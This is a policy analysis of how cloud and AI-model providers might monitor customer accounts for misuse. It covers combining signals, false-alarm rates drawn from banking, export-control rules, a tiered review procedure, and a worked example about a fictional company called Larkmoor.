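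Two signals are independent if an innocent account with the first is no more likely to have the second than any other innocent account, and the same is true of malicious accounts. A new payment card and a blocked question about toxins might be roughly independent, but a new device and a new location aren't, because one business trip can cause both. If half of the innocent accounts with the first signal also had the second, the provider would get 500 false alarms instead of 20, and would still miss nine malicious accounts.

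| Rule for starting a review | Malicious accounts caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of reviews that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | 18 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Both signals, independent | 11 | 9 | 20 | 35% |
| Both signals, often set off together by innocent customers | 11 | 9 | 500 | 2.1% |
| Either signal, independent | 19 | 1 | 2,980 | 0.6% |

In the worst case, every innocent account with the first signal would also have the second, so requiring both would remove no false alarms. The number of malicious accounts caught would stay between 10 and 12 regardless of how the signals overlap. A provider should therefore choose pairs of signals that rarely have the same innocent cause, and test those pairs on its own past accounts.

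Requiring two signals also makes evasion easier, since an attacker who knows the rule has to hide only one of them. It helps if at least one is hard to hide. The number of chip-hours on the bill, for example, is much harder to hide than the country a thief is in.

### Why more serious harm justifies a lower bar

An account is worth reviewing if the chance that it is malicious, multiplied by the harm a review would prevent if it is, exceeds the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs $1,000, including the inconvenience to the customer, and always stops the misuse. If each malicious account would otherwise do $50,000 of damage, reviewing every account with the first signal costs $1.02 million and prevents $900,000 of harm. Reviewing only accounts with both signals costs $31,000 and prevents about $540,000 of harm.

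If each malicious account would do $1 million of damage, the first signal is enough to justify a review. The reviews still cost $1.02 million but prevent $18 million of damage. Waiting for the second signal would save about $990,000 in reviews but allow another $7 million of damage. Nobody can reliably estimate the dollar value of the harm from helping someone with a pathogen, but it would be high enough to justify many false alarms. Anthropic's chikungunya investigation, for example, began with one blocked request, although that request also mentioned a military institute.

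Similarly, the United Arab Emirates central bank's guidance, *Outcomes Analysis and Management Information Systems Reporting*, lets banks consider suppressing alerts for activity that investigators have repeatedly cleared. It advises against doing this for higher-risk customers or transactions.

The threshold for review can also vary with how common misuse is in a group of accounts. Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 accounts belong to resellers, and that these include ten of the 20 malicious ones. The first signal would flag nine malicious resellers and about 20 innocent ones, so 31 percent of the flagged resellers would be malicious. Among the other 98,000 accounts, less than 1 percent of those flagged would be malicious. The provider could reasonably review every reseller that shows the first signal, but wait for a second signal before reviewing other accounts. This works only if the provider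 has good evidence that misuse is more common among resellers.

### What banks know about their false alarms

The rates in these examples are invented, and cloud providers don't appear to have published real ones. Banks have monitored accounts for much longer, and the usual claim is that 90 to 95 percent of their alerts are false. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper hosted by Columbia University, gives that range. NICE Actimize's *Silencing the Noise* says "up to 95%" and attributes the figure to unnamed studies. NICE Actimize sells software for reducing false alarms, so it benefits if banks believe they have a lot of them.

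The figure also measures something different from the 1 percent in the example. MemberCheck's *Transaction Monitoring Tuning* explains that banks normally use "false positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that investigators clear. Statisticians use it to mean the share of innocent cases that the system flags. The first signal above has a false positive rate of 1 percent in the statistical sense and 98 percent in the banking sense, so a provider can't compare a vendor's 95 percent with a classifier's 3 percent.

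*Getting to Effectiveness*, a Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 large American banks, provides better evidence. In 2017, these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and sent the government more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. If each report came from one alert, 96 percent of the alerts led to no report. The real share could be lower, because one report can cover several alerts, or higher, because some reports may start with a tip from a bank clerk. The Institute represents banks and wants the rules changed, so there is reason for some caution about how it presents the results.

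Individual banks can differ greatly from this average. Napier AI, another software company, cites a case from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. A large community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 of them and filed nine reports, or about 0.1 percent. By contrast, *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a live system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to pass on stolen money. Analysts found 61 percent of alerts useful under the older rules and 89 percent under the new system. The trial lasted one month, with three analysts, and covered only one kind of crime, but it shows that the 95 percent figure is not inevitable.

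A system with a low share of false alarms can still miss most of the crime. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) compared two approaches on 1.43 million artificial transactions, of which about 1,700 represented laundering. Simple rules, such as flagging unusually large payments, produced about 150,000 alerts and caught 525 cases. A machine-learning model with a strict threshold produced 72 alerts, of which 64 were right, but it missed the other 1,633 cases, or 96 percent of the laundering. A manager who considered only false alarms would choose the model and catch about an eighth as many cases.

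A bank's false-alarm rate measures how often its own staff were satisfied with an explanation, so some alerts counted as false may have been correct. *Self-Organising Map Based Framework for Investigating Accounts Suspected of Money Laundering* used records from DNB, Norway's largest financial group, that showed which cases the bank's staff considered serious. The records didn't show which cases were money laundering, because the authorities decided that separately. In the United States, MeriTalk reports GAO's finding that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful banks' reports are, so banks get little feedback.

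Follow-up by law enforcement is an imperfect measure of whether a report was useful. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, a median of 4 percent of reports led to further inquiries from law enforcement. But investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, and GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* says that agencies had reviewed at least 60 percent of all reports by December 2019. Some of the reports they reviewed may not have been useful, so the useful share could be well above 4 percent or well below 60 percent.

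Outsiders can't easily measure what proportion of bank alerts are false, because real bank data are confidential. Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023), in *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, made 20,000 artificial alerts from the records of a Danish bank. About 17 percent ended in a report, but the researchers warn that the bank's real share, which they kept secret, may be different. A cloud provider can conclude from this evidence that most of its alerts will probably be false, but it will have to measure the proportion itself.

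### Signals that are enough alone

A confirmed match to a sanctions or export list should always start a review. Renting out even one chip can break OFAC's ban, so the provider has no reason to wait for a second signal. The match must be confirmed because many people and companies share names. When the surveyed banks screened payments and customers against OFAC's list, a median of 0.00004 percent, or one in 2.5 million, were true matches. A clerk can dismiss most false matches in minutes by comparing birth dates or registration numbers, without an enhanced review.

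An owner on a restricted-party list can justify an enhanced review even if the size of its stake is unknown. WilmerHale's *Beware of Affiliates* (2025) describes a red flag that BIS introduced with the Affiliates Rule. If a company knows that a foreign customer has a listed owner but can't determine the percentage owned, it must resolve that question or get a license before going ahead. BIS first suspended the rule until November 9, 2026, according to the Federal Register, and then extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* notes that during the suspension BIS still wants exporters to check that an unlisted subsidiary won't pass goods to its listed parent.

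A credible report from the police or another authority also justifies an enhanced review. The authorities may have seized an attacker's computer or spoken to a victim, so they may have evidence that isn't in the provider's records. The provider should first confirm that the report came from them. It should treat a customer's report that its own key was stolen the same way, since few customers have a reason to make up a theft. An anonymous accusation is weaker evidence because a competitor could have sent it.

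A new parent company in a restricted country justifies an enhanced review when the customer also rents a lot of computing power. These two facts are the main legal test in the remote access rule, so above the rule's threshold the provider has to find out whether it needs a license, even if it thinks the customer is honest. If a Shanghai company bought Larkmoor, and Larkmoor still rented only eight chips, the provider could record the new parent and set an alert for any large order. A model developer whose own terms bar such owners, as Anthropic's do, would have to review the account because of the sale alone.

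For the largest customers, compute use alone can justify an enhanced review. If a provider has 50 customers capable of a 10^26 FLOP training run, it can review each one that approaches that total, since they are few and could do some of the most serious harm. It would be unreasonable to review every customer who doubled a small bill.

### Signals that count only in combination

| Signal | Why it isn't enough | What would make it enough |
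|---|---|---|
| Large rise in chip-hours | Successful companies rent more chips | The customer's explanation doesn't fit the chip readings |
| Training on an account opened for running models | Many customers start training their own models, and classifiers make mistakes | A large rise in chip-hours as well |
| New device or location | Staff travel and replace laptops | New recovery details and a new payment source the same night |
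| New source of payment | Cards expire and companies change banks | The payer has no visible link to the customer, and the only administrator has also changed |
| One blocked question about a toxin or software flaw | It may be curiosity, legitimate work or a classifier's mistake | Similar questions for weeks, or repeated rewording to get around the block |
| Minority stake held by a listed company | A small investor may have no influence | A board seat, a veto over computing budgets or a growing stake |
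| Same address as a listed company | Hundreds of firms can share an office tower | The same directors or telephone number |

In each row, the additional evidence makes the innocent explanation less likely. Two signals from the same log-in shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence.

These placements assume moderate harm. A single blocked question might justify an enhanced review if it asked for detailed instructions for making a pathogen more contagious, because the provider can accept many more false alarms when the potential harm is so severe.

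### Signals too weak to use

A signal is more useful the more common it is among malicious accounts relative to innocent ones. In the example, the first signal was 90 times as common among malicious accounts (90 percent against 1 percent) and the second was 30 times as common. Suppose 30 percent of malicious customers and 25 percent of innocent customers hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN). Adding this signal to the first would raise the share of flagged accounts that are malicious from about 1.8 percent to 2.1 percent.

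Using confidential computing or zero data retention probably does not justify an enhanced review, and treating either as suspicious would discourage customers from protecting their data. A recent founding date does not justify one either, nor does a plain website if the customer rents only a few chips. BIS similarly limits its red flag about home addresses to orders too large for personal use.

A provider can still keep weak signals on file, as they may help a reviewer who is already looking at the account. But it shouldn't start a review just because an account has accumulated many of them, since a privacy-conscious start-up run from someone's home could easily show ten.

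### Nationality and location

Treating a customer's country as a sign of risk burdens many people who have done nothing wrong. This has already happened to bank customers near the US border with Mexico. ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Urges Regulators to Review Effects of BSA/AML Regulations* (2018) reports GAO's estimate that 80 percent of banks in southwestern border communities had closed customer accounts over concerns about money-laundering rules. The estimate doesn't show what share of customers lost accounts. GAO also confirmed that the region was at high risk of money laundering, but customers there were more likely to run cash businesses, so an honest market trader could look much like a launderer.

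An owner's country is often an inefficient signal as well as an unfair one. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 accounts have owners from one country, and five of those 10,000 are malicious. These accounts are three times as likely to be malicious as the rest. Yet a provider that reviewed all of them would investigate 9,995 innocent customers to find five malicious accounts, whereas reviewing the 1,018 accounts flagged by the first signal would find 18.

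Broad risk labels also perform poorly in banking. The banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey considered about 2.36 million customers "high risk", but filed reports on a median of only about 6 percent of them. Such labels can be self-reinforcing. If a provider reviews customers from one country twice as often as others, it will tend to find more misuse among them, and its records will seem to justify the extra reviews.

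A provider can't ignore geography, because some legal tests depend on it. Under the remote access rule, an operator has to know where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and it can't use neutral questions about behavior instead. The 2024 proposal would go further. Its identity checks would apply only to accounts with a foreign customer or beneficial owner, so an American attacker wouldn't be subject to them. Section 7.307 would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict accounts for foreign persons in a whole country if enough people there used American cloud services for cyberattacks or supplied those services to attackers. The Secretary would first have to consider the restriction's effect on legitimate business, and each restriction would expire after a year unless the department extended it.

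The provider can limit the unfairness by considering a customer's country only where a legal test or its own published terms require it, and by applying the exact test. For other purposes, it can compare a customer's location with that customer's past locations. A log-in from Shanghai is unusual for Larkmoor but normal for a customer whose staff have always worked there.

The remote access rule does not depend on citizenship. A software company owned by a Chinese citizen who runs it from Toronto does not fall under the rule, however many chips it rents, but the Toronto subsidiary of a Shanghai company does, even if its manager is Canadian.

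## What a reasonable risk-based procedure looks like

Besides choosing triggers, a provider has to decide how much to learn about each customer, how often to check that the information is still true, and who reviews Larkmoor's file when something changes. Officials and trade groups agree that the procedure should be "risk-based" and "reasonable", but they disagree about whether those words are precise enough to follow.

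In the 2024 cloud proposal, the Department of Commerce defines "risk-based" as "based on an appropriate assessment of the relevant risks". A provider would consider what services it sells, how customers open accounts, what identifying information it can get and who its customers are. A company that rents thousands of chips to strangers over the internet should therefore check its customers more thoroughly than a company that rents single servers to universities it has known for years. The proposal uses "reasonable" throughout without defining it. For example, a provider would have to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who a customer is, but would not have to be certain.

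Banks have also had trouble interpreting "risk-based" and "reasonably designed". FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a proposed rule published in April, says that commenters on an earlier version asked what the terms meant. Several wanted FinCEN to confirm that a program did not have to be "perfect". According to Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026), FinCEN now accepts that a program can be effective without detecting every illicit transaction. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* explains that, under the proposal, firms would direct more attention to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones and update their procedures "promptly" after learning of a significant change in their risks.

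In these uses, "risk-based" means what it does in banking, which is putting more effort where the likely harm is greater. They also suggest that a procedure is reasonable if its steps made sense given what the provider knew at the time. A provider can act reasonably and still be fooled by a good forgery. It acts unreasonably if its sales manager reads about Larkmoor's takeover in a newspaper but it waits for the next annual form to ask about it.

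### Two programs in the 2024 cloud proposal

The proposal, which is not in force, would give providers a choice of two programs. The default is a Customer Identification Program. The provider would verify each foreign customer and its beneficial owners before opening an account, check periodically that the information was still accurate, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* says the program would also cover payment sources and IP addresses, which the equivalent rules for banks do not cover.

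The provider would also need a plan for customers it could not verify. It might refuse to open an account, or allow restricted use while it kept trying to verify the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted the plan to include redress for honest customers who fail the check and for people whose identities others have used. Each year, the provider would have to tell the government when it intended to shut down each unverified account and how it would stop the customer from opening another.

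This program would largely not apply to American customers. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* notes that a provider does not have to keep tracking a customer once it finds that the customer and its owners are US persons. The provider might therefore never learn of a new foreign owner, even though that change would bring back the duty to verify.

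The alternative is the optional program built around red flags, which the proposal calls an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. The board or a senior manager would have to approve and oversee it. If the Secretary of Commerce judged the program good enough, the provider would be exempt from the identification program, including the periodic checks.

| Change at Larkmoor | Identification program | Deterrence program |
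|---|---|---|
| A holding company buys it | Larkmoor must report new beneficial owners | No duty to notice, unless the provider makes ownership a red flag |
| A stranger steals the log-in to its rented server | The provider has the log-in records but no clear duty to examine them | The provider would probably look for this, as unusual activity is a suggested red flag |
| Its order grows from eight chips to 2,000 | No check on how much it uses | No check, unless the provider makes rapid growth a red flag |

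Under either program, the provider would still have to report large training runs.

For accounts that matter at the frontier of AI, a provider needs both programs. A provider that chose only the deterrence program could watch Larkmoor's log-ins closely without ever asking who owns the company, and one with only the identification program could keep flawless ownership files without ever examining a log-in. The exemption makes some sense for the problem behind the 2021 order, because foreign hackers who rent cheap servers for a few weeks don't usually buy a company to do it.

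### The objection that nobody knows what is enough

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition told the department that the proposal offers "no workable standard" for compliance. A provider would have a list of risks to consider but no way to tell which steps each level of risk requires. For example, the proposal doesn't specify what evidence would show that a customer is American, even for a service with very little computing power. The Coalition predicted that providers facing fines of up to $250,000 would protect themselves by demanding documents from everyone.

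It had similar complaints about the deterrence program. The department set no timetable for deciding on applications and could withdraw an exemption at any time, so a provider might spend heavily on a program and gain nothing. One suggested red flag is suspicious identity evidence, but a provider can spot this only if it collects identity evidence, which the exemption was supposed to make unnecessary.

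The Coalition asked for safe harbors, meaning fixed steps that would always count as compliance. A provider could treat customers as American if they signed up from a US internet address, gave a US billing address or simply certified that they were American. It could satisfy the ownership requirement for a foreign company by making at least two good-faith requests around sign-up and asking again every year, apparently even if the customer never answered. These rules would be clear and cheap to follow, but anyone can get a US internet address for a few dollars a month, and a customer with something to hide would ignore the requests.

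Procedures should be flexible because fixed rules go out of date. Some commenters told the Bureau of Industry and Security that a risk-based approach would let providers adjust to new threats. Customers can also exploit a fixed rule once they know it. If a published rule required a review after any tenfold increase, Larkmoor could go from eight chips to 72 and then to 648, in two ninefold steps, without triggering one.

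A regulator can give providers some certainty by publishing fixed periods, such as ten days to finish a review or two years to keep records, because knowing them would help a dishonest customer very little. Knowing the exact level of use that starts a review would help much more, so providers should keep such levels confidential and change them when necessary. An auditor can check that the levels are sensible. The Bureau asked for comments on whether to require audits and whether officials should approve every identification program, so it had not decided how much certainty to offer.

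### Reviews by date and reviews by event

The European Union's *Article 26 Ongoing monitoring of the business relationship* (2024), part of the anti-money-laundering law that applies from July 2027, requires banks and other covered firms to update customer information at least once a year for higher-risk customers and at least every five years for the rest. Firms must also update it when a customer's circumstances change or the firm learns a relevant fact. Springlex's *Article 23 Customer identification data updates in low-risk situations* gives part of a draft standard that would let a firm leave a low-risk customer's data alone only if nothing relevant has changed, no event has called for an update, and the firm has seen no suspicious activity. The five-year limit would still apply.

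The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, published draft guidelines on these duties in June 2026. According to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, events that call for a review include a new owner, unusual behavior, bad press and a change of business. Firms would not automatically need a new copy of a customer's passport when it expires. AMLA intends the principles to apply outside finance too. One that suits cloud providers well is that firms that can't see much of their customers' transactions could use substitutes, such as structured assessments of customer behavior, document reviews and staff reports of anything odd. AMLA expected to finish the guidelines by the end of 2026.

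A 2016 rule made American banks identify and verify a company's beneficial owners each time it opened another account. This trigger worked badly because a company that opens another account, such as a bakery that wants one for payroll, has not usually changed hands. Mondaq's *FinCEN Grants Exceptive Relief to Streamline Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements* reports that FinCEN lifted the requirement in February 2026 in favor of a risk-based approach. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a November 17 proposal to write the change into the rule. The firm welcomes the proposal because collecting the same information repeatedly has little value and annoys customers. The FDIC (2026), which supervises many American banks, also supported it because it would let banks concentrate on the greatest threats.

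The old banking rule would work even worse in the cloud, because a software team might open a new project every week and would soon answer the ownership question out of habit.

Suppose a provider has 1,000 business customers and 50 of them change owners each year. Its signals reveal 35 of these changes within a month but also produce 40 false alarms.

| Method | Checks a year | Sales found | Average delay |
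|---|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone every year | 1,000 | 50, if all answer truthfully | 6 months |
| Check only after a signal | 75 | 35 | Under a month |
| Check after a signal, and ask everyone every five years | 275 | 50, if all answer truthfully | Under a month for 35; 2.5 years for 15 |

Combining the two methods takes about a quarter of the work of annual checks and finds most sales sooner. But two and a half years is a long time for a provider to be wrong about who controls a customer with thousands of chips. A provider has few customers that large, so it can ask them about their ownership every year as well as after every signal.

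California's *SB 1047*, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of computing clusters to check customers who used enough computing power to train a "covered model", broadly one that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million. The operator would have had to record who the customer was and why it wanted the computing power, and assess whether it meant to train such a model. If the customer came back for more, the operator would have had to validate the information and repeat the assessment "prior to each utilization". Operators would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down a customer's models promptly.

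The timing was sensible, because refusing an order is much easier than stopping a job halfway through. But the bill was unclear about what counted as one use. If a customer kept the same 48,000 chips for a year, a takeover in the second month might have gone unchecked until the next order. The maximum fine for a first violation was also small, at $50,000. That would rent those chips for about 16 minutes at $4 per chip-hour, or $192,000 an hour in total.

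### A model procedure in three tiers

The procedure below combines both programs in the 2024 proposal with the EU's refresh limits and SB 1047's check before large jobs. No regulator or company has adopted this procedure. The intervals and deadlines are judgments that a provider could adjust based on its own records.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Up to 1 million TPP (about 63 H100s) | 1 to 12 million TPP | Over 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s) |
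| Hosted models | Ordinary models; personal subscriptions | Business accounts with API keys for the most capable models | Models with some safeguards removed |
| Information held | Name, contact details, payment source, log-ins | Also beneficial owners, ultimate parent, stated purpose | Also a full ownership chart and a plan for each large job |
| Refresh interval | 5 years | 2 years | 1 year, and before each large job |
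| Triggers | Sanctions match, stolen key, severe content alert | Also a new owner, rapid growth, or red flags in combination | Also any change of parent or headquarters, or work that doesn't fit the plan |
| Reviewer | One trained analyst | An analyst, and a second person before any closure | A senior manager with legal, security and technical advice |
| Time limit | 10 working days | 5 working days | 1 day for a temporary decision, 10 working days for a final one |

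The line between Tiers 2 and 3 is the remote access rule's threshold. This also limits training compute, so the provider doesn't need a separate annual limit on FLOP. A customer just below the threshold that ran its chips all year at 40 percent utilization would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of a frontier training run. The provider moves an account up a tier before filling an order that would take it over a line, and counts companies with the same owner together.

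Resellers start in Tier 2, however little they buy, because the provider doesn't know their users. A customer with several services, like Larkmoor, gets one file and the highest tier that any of those services requires. Article 26 similarly requires banks' checks to cover every product a customer uses.

Hosted models fit awkwardly into this scheme. Larkmoor's eight chips alone would put it in Tier 1, but its API key for a capable model puts it in Tier 2, along with many other small companies. Personal subscribers stay in Tier 1 even when they use the same model, because they have no owners to check and there are too many of them for people to review. Automatic checks of requests would apply in every tier, and a severe alert would start a review of even the smallest account.

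The time limits are short by banking standards. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites a 2022 survey of global banks in which a single customer review took between 31 and 210 days. Larkmoor could finish a 30-day training run before the fastest of those reviews ended. A provider that can't reach a conclusion by the deadline should limit the account until it can.

### What happens in an enhanced review

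The reviewer first saves the log-in records, bills, chip readings, current ownership details and whatever text the provider may lawfully keep, because some of this evidence will soon disappear. A hosted-model provider may delete prompts after 30 days, and an intruder who suspects they have been detected can wipe a rented server in minutes.

The provider next checks its own records and staff for an innocent explanation. A support ticket may show that the customer was moving offices, or a salesperson may know that the customer has just raised money. Many reviews can end at this step, within an hour and without contacting the customer.

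If the files don't explain the change, the reviewer asks the customer. A specific question, such as "What were you running on 640 chips between May 3 and May 24?", is harder to answer with a stock phrase than a request to confirm that all use complies with the terms. The reviewer should use contact details that were on file before the change, since a thief may have replaced the current ones.

The reviewer should then check the answer. To check ownership, the reviewer asks for a chart showing the percentage held at each level and compares it with registers and commercial databases. A research plan, a funding announcement or a product already on sale can help confirm the purpose, and the chip readings should fit the work described. When the subject is dangerous, someone who understands the work should read the plan, because a lawyer can't judge whether a set of protein sequences is a sensible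 choice for designing detergent enzymes.

The reviewer can then conclude that the change was harmless, that misuse occurred, or that the question is still open. An open question justifies limiting the account and checking it again on a set date, but usually not closing it.

The file should contain the evidence, the decision, the name of the person who made it and the reasons for rejecting other explanations. This record protects the provider if an official later asks what it knew. It also shows which triggers lead to real cases, so the provider can drop those that never do.

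The provider must report some findings to the authorities, and some require a government license before service can continue. Unlike American banks, cloud providers have no general duty to report suspicious customers, so many of their reports would be voluntary. The provider should decide in advance which findings it will report and to whom.

Finally, the customer needs a way to appeal to someone who took no part in the decision. The provider should tell the customer the reason, unless that would damage an investigation. It should also let the customer retrieve its stored data during the appeal, because a small company that loses its account without warning can lose years of work.

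### Matching the response to the evidence

A provider can respond in many ways short of closing an account. The 2024 proposal's list includes moving a customer to a new account number and accepting only certain trusted methods of payment. A provider could also cap the number of chips a customer can use or block access to the most capable models until a review ends. If a firm can't get updated information on a customer, AMLA's draft similarly lets it temporarily suspend or restrict the customer's transactions before ending the relationship.

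A provider can take a reversible step on weaker evidence than it would need for a permanent one. Disabling a key that someone is using from two continents at once might interrupt an honest customer's work for perhaps an hour. Pausing a training run is more disruptive. At $4 per chip-hour, 2,000 chips cost $192,000 a day, so a provider that pauses a job by mistake should at least waive the rent for the pause. The customer can usually resume from the last saved copy of the model, since developers save copies regularly during training. A hospital that relies on a hosted model to sort urgent messages is less able to wait, so the provider might restrict only the suspicious part of its use.

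Asking a question can also warn a suspect. US law forbids a bank from telling a customer that it has reported them as suspicious. A cloud provider usually has more freedom, but before asking, it should consider whether the recipient could be the wrongdoer and what they could destroy or move.

The provider can safely phone the victim of a stolen key. But if it contacted someone who had secretly sold a verified account, that person would probably warn the buyer, and an organized group of attackers would switch to other accounts the same day. In the last two cases, the provider should preserve the records, look for related accounts and consult the police before it contacts anyone involved, then act against all the accounts together.

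Misuse may continue while the provider waits. If attackers are inside a hospital's network, the provider should cut off their access at once, even if that ends the chance to identify them. If the only question is who owns a quiet account, the provider can wait several days. A routine refresh also helps, because an ownership form that every Tier 3 customer gets each year won't alert a suspect.

### Larkmoor's year

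Larkmoor begins the year in Tier 2. In February, one of its scientists logs in from a conference in Lisbon on a new laptop, and a question about a toxin sets off the content filter. The provider's software records both events. Each has an obvious innocent cause and neither makes the other more suspicious, so nobody opens a review.

At 4 a.m. on April 12, a stranger who has found Larkmoor's key online starts sending requests at 50 times the company's usual rate. The provider's software disables the key within minutes. An analyst saves the logs and calls the number a founder gave at sign-up. The founder finds the key in published code, and Larkmoor gets a new one. The analyst also searches for other accounts used from the same internet address. The review ends that afternoon.

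In July, a holding company in Dublin offers to buy out the founders. The contract requires notice of a sale, so Larkmoor tells the provider two weeks before the deal closes. The ownership chart shows that two sisters each own half of the holding company. The analyst verifies their identities, finds no match on the sanctions lists and confirms their shares in the Irish company records. If the sisters were fronts for someone else, these checks would probably not reveal it.

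In October, Larkmoor asks for 2,000 chips for thirty days. The order comes to 31.7 million TPP, which puts it in Tier 3, so the provider reviews it before supplying any chips. "Protein modeling" is no longer a sufficient description. The reviewer asks what Larkmoor will train, on which data, who will be able to use the model, and how a twelve-person company will pay a $5.76 million bill. Larkmoor sends its research plan and a letter showing that the new owners have invested $15 million. A biologist working for the provider asks why the training data include sequences from viruses that infect people. Larkmoor says the sequences were part of a standard public collection it downloaded, and agrees to remove them.

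The provider approves the order on the condition that Larkmoor reports any change to the plan. On the twelfth day, the chip readings show that most of the chips have stopped training and are running a finished model. The reviewer asks why, and Larkmoor sends the results of a test on its half-trained model. Training resumes the next day. In November, the account returns to eight chips and Tier 2.

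The provider has no practical way to confirm that Larkmoor removed the virus sequences. It also can't control the finished model, because Larkmoor can copy it to its own computers. The procedure also would not have flagged a scientist fine-tuning a free model on the usual eight-chip server.

### Providers with few staff

The proposal would let a provider fit its program to its size, and a company that only resells another provider's cloud could adopt that provider's identification program. AMLA's draft accepts manual monitoring, as long as the firm can explain it, tests it regularly and keeps records.

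Suppose a small provider has 500 customers, of which 470 are in Tier 1, 27 in Tier 2 and three in Tier 3. The intervals in the table would require about 94, 14 and three refreshes a year, or roughly two a week. One person could manage that alongside other work, especially since a Tier 1 refresh may be a short form. Enhanced reviews would be less predictable, so the provider could hire an outside specialist for them when needed, and ask a director to act as the second person before closing an account.

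Limits built into the service can save more work. If no new account can rent more than 63 H100s without approval, a customer has to contact the provider before growing past Tier 1, so the provider needs no software to detect that growth. The provider can also buy nightly list screening and disable stolen keys automatically, which matters for a company with no overnight staff.

### Sharing warnings

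An attacker banned by one provider can open an account with another the same day. The 2024 proposal would encourage providers to join a consortium that develops ways to analyze shared data without exposing customers' private information. Membership would help a provider seeking an exemption, and the consortium would share its tools and expertise with smaller firms. The proposal's limits on disclosing customer records would not prevent providers from exchanging threat information.

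A useful warning to other providers might contain the internet address that a key thief used or the name of a shell company that appeared on several fraudulent accounts. Sharing every suspicion would do more harm than good. The signal in the earlier example flagged about 1,000 innocent accounts along with 18 malicious ones. If the provider shared the whole list and others acted on it, the innocent customers could lose access to several clouds.

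When providers warn each other, they should share findings from completed reviews, not unreviewed alerts, and describe the supporting evidence. Each warning needs an expiry date and a way to correct it, because companies get sold and internet addresses pass to new users. A provider that receives a warning should review the relevant account and reach its own conclusion.

### What providers say they do

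The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, told the department that cloud providers have long run programs against fraud and abuse. It wanted officials to work with the industry to measure how well those programs work before imposing new ones. It also said providers can't monitor what customers run on their servers and have "no way of knowing" when a customer is training an AI model, so it asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own statements.

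That is true of the software and data on a rented machine, but not always of training, which researchers have recognized from chip readings like those CoreWeave collects. CoreWeave presents its readings as a way to find faults and keep customers' jobs running. A provider that used such readings to check customers' stated purposes would need the customers' agreement and some staff to investigate mismatches.

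AWS says its staff can't look inside customers' virtual machines, but it could still use bills, log-ins and ownership records to apply most of the model procedure to customers who rent its chips. It has more information on its hosted-model service, where it runs automatic abuse detection.

The model developers have described more of the review itself, including Anthropic's risk scores and OpenAI's plan to let customers respond to an alert with evidence. These are the companies' own descriptions of their tools and powers. To judge whether the reviews are reasonable, an outsider would also need to know how many accounts each company reviews, how long a review takes and how often the company reverses a decision on appeal.

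## Does account monitoring reduce malicious use?

When a provider disables Larkmoor's stolen key, the thief loses access to Larkmoor's account. If the thief buys another key the same evening, the provider has protected Larkmoor but hasn't reduced misuse. Direct evidence on the overall effect is thin. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained in April 2024, more than three years after the first presidential order on cloud customers, that the government still had no reliable data on which services attackers used, how much harm they did, or how far identity checks would reduce it. The case for monitoring therefore rests on an argument with four premises:

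1. Dangerous users depend on commercial providers.
2. The changes that matter leave traces that a provider can see.
3. Reviews separate dangerous accounts from innocent ones well enough.
4. Users who are stopped do not simply go elsewhere.

The argument is fairly strong for someone who wants to train a frontier model, but weak for someone who wants to break into a hospital's network with a model a few months old.

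### How much computing power is for rent

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) uses Epoch's data to estimate how much of the world total a customer could rent. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. King subtracts sales to China, sales to companies with no cloud business and the chips set aside for leading American developers, among other things, which leaves the equivalent of about 9 million H100s.

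Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and notes that both own very little of this hardware. Since even these leading developers rent, a criminal group that wanted thousands of connected chips would presumably have to rent them too, though a government might not.

Chinese companies are the best-documented example of dependence on rented chips. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. A B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so Tencent's access is about 40 times the remote access rule's threshold. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 chips of the same generation in Indonesia. Tan considers that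 enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. Those chips roughly equal 5,000 H100s, which would take more than a year and a half to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP.

These rentals were legal when Tan wrote in May, and most of the companies were presumably doing ordinary commercial work. The rentals show how much a customer can rent from abroad but don't measure misuse.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up all the sources of compute available to Chinese companies, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the smuggled part.

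| Around the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| World total | 20 million | |
| Available to rent | 9 million | |
| Available to Chinese companies from all sources | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |
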